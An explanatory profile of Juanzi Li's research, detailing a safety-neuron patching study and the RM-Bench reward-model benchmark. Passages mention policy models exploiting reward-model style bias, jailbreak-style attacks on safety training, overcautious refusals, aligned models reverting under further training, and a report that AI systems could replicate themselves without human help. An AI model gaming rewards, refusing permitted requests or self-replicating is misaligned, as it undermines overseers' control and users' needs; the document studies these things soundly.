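# Juanzi Li's research at Tsinghua on safety neurons and reward model evaluation

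## Juanzi Li, the Knowledge Engineering Group and the GLM models

Juanzi Li (李涓子) is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where she works in the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG). The group also produced the GLM family of language models, and the company Zhipu grew out of it. Li has spent most of her career on knowledge graphs, databases that hold facts in a form a program can search and combine. Her main work relevant to AI safety is two studies from 2024. One locates the neurons through which safety training changes a language model's behaviour. The other, RM-Bench, tests whether reward models, which score answers during training, respond to content or to style.

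Li is the last author of both papers. In this field, the last author is by convention the senior researcher who supervised the work, and the first author is the person, often a doctoral student, who did most of it. Jianhui Chen is first author of the safety neuron study and Yantao Liu of RM-Bench. Being last author is decent evidence that Li guided the projects and stands behind the results, but it does not show who had the ideas, who ran the experiments, or how closely Li followed the details. "Li's research" therefore means the work of a group.

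### Career and group

Li earned a bachelor's degree (1986) and a master's degree (1989) in computer science at Shanxi University in Taiyuan, then a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2000. After postdoctoral work in Tsinghua's electronic engineering department, she joined the computer science department in 2001. Her faculty page, Tsinghua University's *Juanzi LI*, also lists years of applied work for Xinhua, the state news agency. She is fourth author of the national standard for marking up Chinese news text and led the project that built software for it, which Xinhua used in its editing systems.

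Some profiles credit Li with founding KEG, and Tech Buzz China's *LI Juanzi (李娟子)* (2026) dates the founding to 2001. That date is wrong. The group's own profile on OpenI, a Chinese platform for sharing AI projects, dates KEG to 1996, five years before Li joined the department, and doesn't name a founder. The error may come from confusing the group's founding with Li's arrival in 2001. Tech Buzz China also wrongly credits Li with CN-DBpedia, a Chinese knowledge graph that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built, so its other details need checking too.

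Outside the group, Li now directs the Knowledge Intelligence Research Center in Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to her speaker page on Underline, a site that hosts conference recordings. She also heads the Chinese Information Processing Society's committee on language and knowledge computing.

### Knowledge graphs and answers in explicit steps

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple made up of two things and the relation between them, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The things are the points of the graph, and the relations are the lines that join them. An ontology defines which types of thing and which relations the graph may contain.

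Two organisations that build graphs separately will choose different vocabularies. One writes "author" where the other writes "creator", so a program that uses both graphs has to work out which terms correspond. Li and Tang Jie, a colleague at KEG who later led the GLM work, addressed this problem with RiMOM (risk minimisation based ontology mapping). Several methods propose matches, some from the words and some from the structure of the graphs. The program then picks the match with the lowest risk, which in decision theory means the expected loss from error. The first version treated the choice as a Bayesian decision. A later one adjusted the mix of methods to the task, because no fixed combination worked well on every pair of ontologies.

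ArnetMiner (2008), with Tang as first author and Li as a co-author, applied similar techniques to data about researchers. The system collected researchers' web pages and publication records, extracted fields such as affiliation, and distinguished between authors with the same name. Users could search it for experts on a subject. The paper won a 2020 test-of-time award from SIGKDD, the main professional body for data mining.

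With KEPLER (2019), Xiaozhi Wang, Li and colleagues tried to put knowledge from a graph into a language model. The model turns a short text description of each entity into a vector, a list of numbers. Training adjusts the vectors so that, for a true triple, the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector. The model also continues to train on filling in hidden words, so that it keeps its language ability. The knowledge is stored in the model's weights, where people cannot look it up as they could in the graph.

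KQA Pro, which Shulin Cao and colleagues released in 2020 with Li as a co-author, makes the reasoning explicit. It pairs each of its nearly 120,000 questions with a small program that finds the answer in a knowledge graph. For example, a question might be "Which has more inhabitants, the capital of France or the capital of Italy?" Its program would run as follows.

1. Find the entity France, then follow the relation "capital" to reach Paris.
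2. Find the entity Italy, then follow the same relation to reach Rome.
3. Look up the population of both cities and return the one with the larger number, which is Rome.

If the answer is wrong, a reader can see whether the program used the wrong relation or the graph contained an outdated population figure. A language model that answers only "Rome" leaves no such record, and an explanation it writes afterwards may not match the computation that produced the answer.

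The group's later titles show a recurring interest in this difference. Several talks on Underline's page are about making question answering "transparent" or "interpretable". The closest to the safety work is *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), by Wang and colleagues with Li as last author. They found single neurons whose activity predicted the right label on a task such as judging a sentence's sentiment, and disturbing those neurons damaged performance on that task. Wang is also a co-author of the safety neuron study. Another talk, by Hao Peng and colleagues, covers pitfalls in evaluating event extraction, the task of finding events in text, so the group was already examining evaluation methods before RM-Bench.

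### Li's part in GLM and Zhipu

GLM stands for General Language Model. In the lecture slides *GLM*, Tang dates the 130-billion-parameter GLM-130B to August 2022, the chat model ChatGLM to March 2023 and GLM-4 to January 2024. Tang pairs each of the group's systems with one of OpenAI's, matching ChatGLM with ChatGPT and the programming model CodeGeeX with Codex, but concedes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown a generation gap between the two sides.

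The author lists of the GLM papers give little support for the idea that Li built these models, which readers can infer from profiles that call her a founder of Zhipu. She is not listed on the original GLM paper (2021), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, or the GLM-130B paper (2022), by Aohan Zeng and colleagues; Tang is last author of both. She is listed on the 2024 report on the ChatGLM family, among more than fifty members of "Team GLM", but the list is alphabetical by given name, so her position in it doesn't indicate how much she did. The lists suggest that Li belonged to the wider team by 2024 and that others designed and trained the early models.

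Her role in the company is much better documented. Li co-founded Zhipu, whose legal name in English is Knowledge Atlas Technology, in June 2019. She initially held about 4 percent of it, while Tang held about 22 percent. Shortly before the stock-market listing, she was still one of the controlling shareholders, a group of founders and holding entities that had agreed to act together and owned about a third of the shares. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Launch of GLM-5.2* (2026), a stock-exchange notice of June 15, names Li as a non-executive director, a board member without a management post. She thus has a financial interest in the GLM models, which matters when benchmarks from her group rank them against competitors.

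Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. It was the first major Chinese generative-AI startup to go public, according to China Daily (2026), and ended the day worth about US$7.4 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The newest GLM model is GLM-5.4. Zhipu opened it to all subscribers of its coding service on November 23, 2026, and planned to give developers wider access after a safety assessment, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

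Li's views on the dangers of such models are harder to establish. On her faculty page she describes her research in technical terms, such as ontology matching, news mining and the search for experts in social networks. The talk titles on Underline's page concern knowledge graphs, question answering and the extraction of facts from text, and none is about AI risk or regulation. The main evidence of her concerns is the papers, which show an interest in how models store knowledge and whether tests measure what they should. They do not show where she stands on existential risk or government policy.

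### Training a chat model

Both safety studies analyze part of how developers turn raw text into a chat model.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text that has been split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, this penalty is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. For the original GLM, Du and colleagues used a variant in which they removed stretches of text from a passage and trained the model to regenerate them token by token, using the surrounding text as context.

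A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on instructions paired with good answers, which developers collect. It uses the same kind of penalty, normally applied only to the answers. Some examples can pair harmful requests with refusals, which is one way developers train the model for safety.

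Good answers are easier to recognise than to write, and the third stage exploits this. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic method developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The standard assumption is that

P(answer A is better than answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

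Training raises this probability for the answers people preferred. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73 percent chance that A is better, and a lead of 3 points corresponds to about 95 percent.

The reward model then replaces the human judges. The language model being trained, now called the policy model, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the model produced by SFT. Without this penalty, the policy model tends to find odd texts that score highly but that people don't like. Even with it, errors in the reward model carry over to the policy model. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores regardless of content, the policy model learns to write long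 answers. RM-Bench tests reward models for this kind of fault.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It works on the same pairs of better and worse answers and compares the policy model π with a frozen copy of its starting point, π_ref. The quantity that training pushes up is

β · [log(π(better) / π_ref(better)) − log(π(worse) / π_ref(worse))],

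where π(better) is the probability that the model gives to the better answer, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training ties the model to its starting point. In words: relative to where it began, the model should become more inclined to give the better answer than the worse one. The expression takes the place of the difference in rewards in the formula above. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under the same assumption about preferences, the best policy for this objective is also the best policy for the reward-model version with its drift penalty. In practice the two methods can still give different models, because training is never perfect and the data are finite.

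All of these stages change the model's weights, which changes the numbers it computes when it processes a prompt. Modern language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block expands the token's vector into a longer middle vector, applies a nonlinear function and then shrinks it back. A neuron is one number in that middle vector, and its value on a given token is its activation. If the activations are h₁, h₂, …, the block's output is h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …, where each v is a fixed vector learned in training. A neuron's activation therefore determines how much of its vector is added to the output, with zero adding nothing.

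This simple sum lets researchers overwrite one neuron's activation, leave the rest alone and watch how the answer changes. Finding the right neurons is difficult because there are so many. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons in each, about 352,000 in total. Neurons can also be hard to interpret, since the same one often responds to several unrelated things.

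### Safety research at other Chinese universities

Safety is a secondary but productive area of research for Li's group. Some groups at other Chinese universities work mainly on safety, and they mostly study how models behave rather than how they work internally.

Minlie Huang, who works in the same Tsinghua department as Li and whose name also appears on the ChatGLM report, leads a conversational AI group that builds safety tests and defences. In *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024), Zhexin Zhang and colleagues from that group tested 16 AI agents on 2,000 cases involving tool use, and none reached a safety score of 60 percent. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Training these models on safe answers from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved their safety surprisingly little until the researchers addressed specific faults in the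 examples. Short or formulaic reasoning worked about as well as long chains of thought, and the models learned it more easily.

Xudong Pan, Min Yang and colleagues at Fudan University study dangerous capabilities in AI. In 2025 they reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could set up a running copy of themselves without human help. Their work is much closer than anything in Li's papers to the worries about loss of control that dominate Western discussion of extreme risk.

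Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University has more in common with Li's, because it also works on the training process. Its Safe RLHF method (2023) trains two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, so that a gain on one cannot hide a loss on the other. The safety neuron study uses a cost model from this work to measure how harmful an answer is. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Jiaming Ji and colleagues found that aligned models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. If further training can undo safety training that easily, safety training may have changed rather little inside the network, and researchers can try to locate a small change neuron by neuron.

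## Locating the neurons that safety training changes

Li's group looked for neurons behind a specific ability two years before it turned to safety. Its 2022 study of skill neurons used tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as classifying a film review as positive or negative. For each task, Wang and colleagues first trained a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors placed before the text to steer the model towards the right label without changing its weights. They then recorded each neuron's activation on these vectors and used its average as a threshold.

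An activation above the threshold counts as a prediction of "positive" and one below it as "negative", or the reverse if that is more accurate. The neuron's score is the share of reviews classified correctly. Suppose a neuron's average activation, used as the threshold, is 0.4, but its activation reaches 0.7 on most favourable reviews and only 0.1 on most hostile ones. Its activation alone is then enough to predict the label of most reviews, so it counts as a skill neuron.

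This method needs a label to predict, and open-ended answers don't have one. A refusal, a warning and a harmless partial answer can all be safe replies to the same request, and an answer that starts out safe can become harmful fifty tokens later.

Activation patching, the usual way to test whether a neuron causes a behaviour, has a similar limit. In the standard setup, researchers run one model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They copy some activations from the first run into the second and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely as the next token. This setup doesn't fit safety training, because the difference to be explained is between two models that read the same prompt, and it shows only over a long answer.

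Chen, Wang and colleagues adapted both steps to this situation in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024). A revised version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, was published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It names Lei Hou, also at Tsinghua, as corresponding author, which suggests that Li shared the senior role.

### Three stages of the same model

For the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues used three open models of similar size, Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b. They first trained each one with SFT on about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots. They then applied DPO, using about 42,500 pairs of answers from HH-Harmless, a dataset in which people had marked the more harmful answer in each pair. This gave them a base model, an SFT model and a DPO model in each family.

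They trained the models with (IA)³, a method that leaves every original weight unchanged and learns one multiplier for each activation it is applied to. They applied it only to the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. If a neuron's activation is 0.6 and its multiplier is 0.9, the model passes on 0.54, which scales the same output vector as before. A neuron therefore keeps its meaning through training, so it is reasonable to compare its activation in two models. There are only 0.005 percent as many multipliers as weights that full fine-tuning would adjust, yet training them worked fairly well. On a set of harmful questions, the Llama 2 DPO model reached a cost score of −11.8, where lower is safer, against −14.0 for Meta's own chat version.

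### The change score

To find candidate neurons, Chen and colleagues let the SFT model answer 200 prompts, with up to 256 tokens for each answer. They then ran both the SFT model and the DPO model over this same text and recorded every neuron's activation at each point where the model predicts a token of the answer. Because both models read identical text, the activations line up token by token. For each neuron, the change score is the root mean square of the differences:

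change score = √( Σ (a_SFT − a_DPO)² / T )

Here a_SFT and a_DPO are the neuron's activations in the two models. The sum runs over all tokens generated for all prompts, and T is the number of those tokens, about 40,000 in this experiment.

For example, over a three-token answer, a neuron might have activations of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 in the SFT model and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the DPO model. The differences are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Their plain average is zero, which would suggest that training had not changed the neuron. The score is instead the square root of the mean of their squares. The squares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, their mean is about 0.047, and the square root of that is about 0.22. This is very high for the study, where only 876 neurons in Llama 2, about a quarter of one percent, scored above 0.1.

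Chen and colleagues ranked all neurons by this score and took the top 20,000 as the safety neurons. That is 5.7 percent of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. The cut-off score was around 0.035 in all three models.

### Patching a whole answer

A high score shows only that a neuron behaves differently after safety training. To test whether the difference matters, the researchers repeated activation patching at every token of an answer:

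1. Run the DPO model on the text so far and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the SFT model on the same text, overwrite those neurons with the saved values and leave all others as they are.
3. Take the next token from this patched model, add it to the text and start again.

The patched model generates all the text, and the DPO model only supplies activation values for it. Chen and colleagues also did this patching with the base model in place of the SFT model.

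The researchers scored the answers with the cost model from Peking University's Safe RLHF work, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. An SFT answer that suggested pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4, while a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. GPT-4's scores for the same answers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of −0.77 (negative because GPT-4 gave safer answers higher marks). But the cost model is a learned scorer, and the scores from such models can depend on an answer's style as well as its content. The researchers cut the test answers off at 128 tokens, so they didn't score any harm that came later.

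### How much safety the neurons restore

The main result in both versions of the paper is that patching about 5 percent of neurons restores 90 percent or more of safety performance. The 2024 version does not define that percentage, and the definition makes a large difference.

Gemma's results on BeaverTails, a set of questions likely to draw harmful answers, show why. The SFT model scores −8.2, the patched model −12.6 and the DPO model −13.6. The patched score is 93 percent of the DPO score, but the SFT score is already 60 percent of it without any patching. A more sensible measure is the share of the gap between SFT and DPO that patching closed, which is 4.4 points out of 5.4, or 81 percent.

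The same calculation for all of the patched SFT models in the 2024 version gives these shares of the gap:

| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

A share above 100 percent means the patched model scored as safer than the DPO model. Only three of the twelve results exceed 90 percent, and the average is 84 percent.

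The published version apparently defines the causal effect as the share of the gap closed. This definition appears in Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, an unsigned online summary of the paper, which also lists results for a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B. For patched SFT models, the listed shares range from 68 to 101 percent and average 83 percent. If the summary copied the figures correctly, "over 90%" is true of some models and test sets but too high as a general description. Closing about 83 percent of the gap with 5 percent of the neurons would still be a substantial result.

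Patching the same neurons into base models recovered less, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the base and DPO models on BeaverTails in all three families in the 2024 version. Part of the shortfall comes from how the researchers chose the neurons. When they compared the Llama 2 base model directly with the DPO model, on text the base model had written, the top 20,000 neurons from that comparison closed about 90 percent of the gap. The best set of neurons depends on which model is being patched, so a model's "safety neurons" are a less definite group than the name suggests.

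### Controls, repeat runs and transfer

To test whether the choice of neurons matters, Chen and colleagues copied activations from a safer model into 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the safety neurons, and found no effect. The two groups differed significantly, with a largest p-value of about one in 870,000. They also patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the benefit shrank quickly as the change scores fell. This second control is more useful because it shows that the score tracks a neuron's effect beyond the very top of the ranking.

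Neither control accounts for the size of a neuron's usual activation. The change score measures absolute differences, so the ranking favours neurons that are already strongly active. A neuron whose usual activation is 2.0 moves by 0.1 when its multiplier changes by 5 percent, while one whose usual activation is 0.1 would have to double to move as much. A random sample of equally active neurons would have been a harder test.

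The researchers also repeated the training with five random seeds. The five resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95 percent, and patching them gave similar scores, so the neurons aren't an accident of one training run. This is still limited evidence of stability, because every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data.

Chen and colleagues chose the neurons using HH-Harmless prompts, and patching them made the models safer on four other collections, including prompts that people had written to get round a model's safety training. So the neurons do not simply react to the wording of one dataset. Patching hardly reduced general language ability. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed at 5.4 for the Llama 2 SFT model and rose from 7.5 to 7.6 for Gemma.

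Chen and colleagues identified which neurons matter for safety but say they did not learn how those neurons work. Researchers can check which words a neuron's output vector makes more likely. For the top safety neurons in Llama 2, these included words about food, connecting words such as "and" and "with", and closing brackets. None had an evident connection with safety. This doesn't fit the explanation from earlier work on the small model GPT-2, which had found vectors that promoted toxic words and attributed safer output to avoiding those vectors.

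The location of the neurons also varies by model. In Llama 2 and Mistral they are mostly in the deeper layers, while in Gemma they cluster in the first and last layers. The researchers attribute this to differences in architecture, but did not test that explanation.

### What the training method builds in

Using (IA)³ makes the neurons comparable across the base, SFT and DPO models, which differ only in the multipliers on their feed-forward neurons. Overwriting all of those neurons' activations in the base model with the DPO model's would therefore produce exactly the DPO model's answers. The experiment could not have found that safety depends on changes to the attention blocks, because training left those blocks unchanged.

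The experiment could show how concentrated the effect is, and it might have found that half the neurons were needed. But the result may depend on the training method. Full fine-tuning can spread small changes over billions of weights, and it can alter what a neuron responds to and what it adds to the output. The change score would then compare two neurons that share a position but no longer have the same function. Chen and colleagues list this among their limitations. It is the main reason for caution in applying the 5 percent figure to commercial systems, since most developers of large models do not train them by rescaling activations alone.

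A similar problem affects their conclusion that safety neurons are already present in pretrained models and that safety training uses them. All the original weights were frozen, so training could only use neurons that were already there. The result shows that a pretrained model can behave much more safely if its activations are set correctly, but not that pretraining produced neurons specialised for safety.

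Patching needs an aligned model to supply the activations, and anyone who has one can use it instead of patching another model. The method is therefore a tool for studying safety training and doesn't replace it.

### The alignment tax

Training a model to be safer often makes it less helpful, a loss known as the alignment tax. To look for a cause, Chen and colleagues trained models on seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information from text, then ranked the neurons by change score for each. In Llama 2, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, while those for the other abilities resembled them much less.

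About 15,000 neurons were important in both the model trained for harmlessness and the one trained for helpfulness. The researchers copied these neurons' activations from one model to the other. In the table, a rise in cost means the answers became less safe, and a rise in reward means they became more helpful, according to a separate reward model.

| Model | Helpful activations in the safe model | Safe activations in the helpful model |
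|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | cost +9.7, reward +9.3 | cost −12.9, reward −3.5 |
| Mistral | cost +7.4, reward +7.3 | cost −11.9, reward −1.1 |
| Gemma | cost +2.8, reward +2.1 | cost −8.3, reward −2.9 |

Each transfer improved either safety or helpfulness and worsened the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations of the same neurons. If so, a developer could not remove the tax by training the two in separate parts of the network without first moving one of them to other neurons.

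The patching supports the claim that these neurons affect both scores. It is weaker evidence about the alignment tax as developers usually understand it, because the researchers also measured helpfulness on BeaverTails. When a question asks for something harmful, a refusal is safe but almost by definition unhelpful, so the two scores would conflict regardless of the model's internal workings. The more serious tax is a loss on ordinary requests, such as worse code or needless refusals. Connecting the shared neurons with that loss would require repeating the transfer on harmless questions.

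The effects also differ in size. In Mistral, the helpful activations raised the reward by 7.3 points, but the safe activations lowered it by only 1.1 while making answers much safer. If the two goals were simply competing for the same neurons, one might expect the loss to be closer in size to the gain.

### Predicting harm before the answer begins

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the neurons could predict a harmful answer before the model began writing it. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt and labelled the prompt by whether the answer that followed got a cost score above zero. They then trained a logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Using 1,500 safety neurons from Llama 2 and training prompts from BeaverTails, the classifier averaged 79.4 percent accuracy on four other datasets. Papernotes gives 76.2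 percent for the published version.

In the appendix to the 2024 version, a classifier trained on 1,500 random neurons reached 78.8 percent and did slightly better than the safety neurons on three of the four datasets. Always guessing the more common label would score about 61.5 percent on average (the paper's table gives 65.8, which doesn't match the average of its four entries). Llama 2's activations therefore do contain a usable warning before the answer starts, but that warning is spread widely through the network. When only 150 neurons were used, the safety neurons had a modest lead over random ones, 77.8 percent to 75.0.

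This makes the detector poor evidence for the special role of safety neurons. It does not undermine the patching results, since a neuron can carry information about an outcome without helping to cause it. The detector is also less tested as a safeguard than it first appears. The researchers found that the remaining answers were safer on average when they used a detector of this kind to block requests, but they did not report how many harmless requests it would block.

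### Later searches for safety neurons

Other researchers have since found much smaller groups of safety neurons. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that these neurons make up less than 1 percent of a model's parameters and are mostly in the attention blocks and early layers. This figure is hard to compare with Chen's 5 percent because Zhao and colleagues define a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix in the network, and they identified the important ones by removing them.

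Removal tests whether a model needs certain neurons to stay safe, while patching tests whether those neurons are enough to make a less safe model safer. A network can have several routes to a refusal, so removing one neuron may have little effect because others compensate. Papernotes presents this as an argument for patching and lists low causal effects, mostly between −10 and 30 percent, for neurons chosen by a pruning method and by SN-Tune, the method of Zhao and colleagues. But the comparison used models in which training had changed only feed-forward activations, so a method that finds most of its neurons in the attention blocks was unlikely to do well.

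Two studies from 2026 extend the search to new settings. One, *Who Transfers Safety?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looks for safety neurons across languages, because models are often less safe in languages with little training data. The researchers first found safety neurons for each language separately, then identified a small subset that the languages share and that regulates safe behaviour in all of them. Chen and colleagues had tested transfer between sets of prompts. Sharing across languages is stronger evidence that such neurons respond to more than surface wording.

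The other study, *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes inside the model, to find neurons involved in successful attacks. Some of these neurons contributed to several kinds of attack. Others hindered safety training when tuned along with the rest, so the researchers developed a defence that trains only selected neurons. This defence is more practical than patching because it doesn't require running a second, safer model alongside the first.

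In *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a November 2025 talk on work at Peking University, the speaker argued that training a model for a special task leaves its earlier safety mechanisms in place but masks them with stronger, task-specific ones. The team's method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of added weights on harmful prompts alone, without example answers. It made reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning ability. This fits the Tsinghua finding that changing a limited set of activations can make a pretrained model behave much more safely.

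## RM-Bench: testing whether reward models judge content or style

An open reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly described the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition and got 4.48. The second replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" and got 4.47. The third kept that error, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and got the highest score, 4.66.

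Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) use this example in *RM-Bench* to show that a one-word error barely changes the model's score and that the model rewards length. The physics is less clear-cut than they suggest, since the cat's state is entangled with that of a radioactive atom. Even so, the extra clause contains nothing that should raise the score. Yantao Liu was then at Fudan University, while Li and two other authors were at Tsinghua. KEG hosts the data.

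Earlier tests could not show these faults. The most widely used was RewardBench (2024), by Nathan Lambert and colleagues. Like RM-Bench, it checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers to a prompt the higher score. To save work, the builders of such tests often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. The two answers then differ in facts, length, vocabulary and layout, so a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style.

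Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, points out that right and wrong answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions marked the final result in different ways, so a model could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

### Why training can reward style

Training a reward model raises the probability it gives to the preferred answer in each pair, which amounts to minimising

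loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Here y_c is the answer people preferred, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ is the function that turns a lead in score into a probability. If the preferred answer leads by 3 points, the loss is about 0.05. The correct cat answer leads the one-word error by 0.01, which would give a loss of 0.69, almost the same as no lead. It trails the longer wrong answer by 0.18, which would give a loss of 0.79.

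If people chose the longer answer in most training pairs, a reward model can reduce this loss by scoring longer answers higher, since length is much easier to detect than a factual error.

RM-Bench measures accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the correct response higher than the incorrect one, i.e. r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r). The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a model gets full credit for a pair even if it scores the correct response only 0.01 higher.

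### How the group built the answer pairs

For the chat questions, Liu and colleagues started with the prompts in AlpacaEval and removed 286 that did not depend on factual knowledge, which left 519. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the correct answers. To get wrong ones, the researchers showed it 23 examples of sentences with an error inserted, such as a third cruciate ligament in the knee, and had it corrupt each correct answer in the same way. People then checked that the original answer was right and that the corrupted one contained a real error, and the researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed.

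The first version of the paper gives the number of remaining chat prompts as 183 in the text and 129 in a table. The chat results are consistent with 183, but later researchers used 129, the number listed in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026).

For code and mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each problem several times, with some randomness. They checked the code with unit tests, which run a program on known cases, and the mathematics against known solutions. They kept one right and one wrong answer for each problem and dropped problems that GPT-4o always solved or always failed. One coding task requires rounding 14.5 up to 15. The wrong program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which returns 14, and the longer version of the answer includes a false statement that this function meets the requirement.

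This left 228 code samples and 529 mathematics samples. But the paper reports only 447 mathematics prompts at the start, so either some problems appear more than once or one of the figures is wrong.

The safety set has two parts. In 157 cases, the request sounds alarming but is harmless, such as asking how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right answer helps, and the wrong one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious. In the other 284 cases, the request is harmful and the right answer is a refusal. The wrong answers came from an open model without the usual safety limits. These pairs break the paper's rule of taking both answers from the same model. Telling help from refusal is also much easier than finding one wrong word.

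GPT-4o's original answers were usually long and formatted in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one. In chat, the right answers average 40 tokens when concise, 351 when detailed and 423 with formatting.

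The control for style is imperfect. In chat, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens, 55 more than detailed right ones, so a preference for length can affect even comparisons within one style. In code, concise right answers average 503 tokens and formatted ones 664, a much weaker contrast in length than in chat.

### The style matrix

Comparing every right answer with every wrong answer gives nine results per prompt. Liu and colleagues arrange the accuracies in a 3×3 matrix. These invented figures, in percent, show how it works:

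| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Detailed | 95 | 72 | 30 |
| Formatted | 97 | 90 | 74 |

- Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both answers have the same style: (70 + 72 + 74) / 3 = 72 percent.
- Easy accuracy is the average below the diagonal, where the right answer is longer or better formatted: (95 + 97 + 90) / 3 = 94 percent.
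- Hard accuracy is the average above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has that advantage: (20 + 10 + 30) / 3 = 20 percent.

The overall average is 62 percent. A real model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored very similarly in chat, with accuracies of 72.1 percent on normal comparisons, 93.3 percent on easy ones and 18.6 percent on hard ones. It often picked the right answer when the styles matched, but usually preferred a wrong answer that was better presented.

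Liu and colleagues compare these scores with the 50 percent expected from random guessing, but this comparison can be misleading for hard accuracy. A model that rated responses only by style would score 100 percent on easy pairs, about 50 on normal ones and 0 on hard ones. Its average would be 50, the same as guessing, although its choices would be completely predictable. A hard accuracy below 50 percent therefore means that style outweighed content, even if the model could detect many of the errors.

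### The results in October 2024

Liu and colleagues ranked 36 reward models. None was a GLM model, so Li's stake in Zhipu does not directly affect the ranking. The table shows percentage scores for three of the top models and two with unusual profiles.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
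| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

The paper's abstract describes 46.6 percent as the average performance of state-of-the-art models under style interference. The figure is actually the accuracy of one model, Skywork, on the hard pairs. Skywork had the best overall average, but several other models did better on those pairs.

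Skywork's overall hard accuracy, however, overstates its performance outside safety. It scored 33.9 percent in chat, 28.4 in mathematics and 30.7 in code, an average of 31. The four areas count equally, so it must have scored about 93 percent on the hard safety pairs, where the right and wrong answers differ most obviously.

SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests the opposite bias, towards short or plain answers. In mathematics it scored 60.0 percent on hard pairs, 52.3 on normal and 44.5 on easy, which is close to guessing with a preference for brevity. It did much better in chat, where its 82.7 percent accuracy on normal pairs was the highest in the chat results table. High accuracy on hard pairs alone doesn't prove that a model is judging content, so interpreting it requires the normal and easy figures too.

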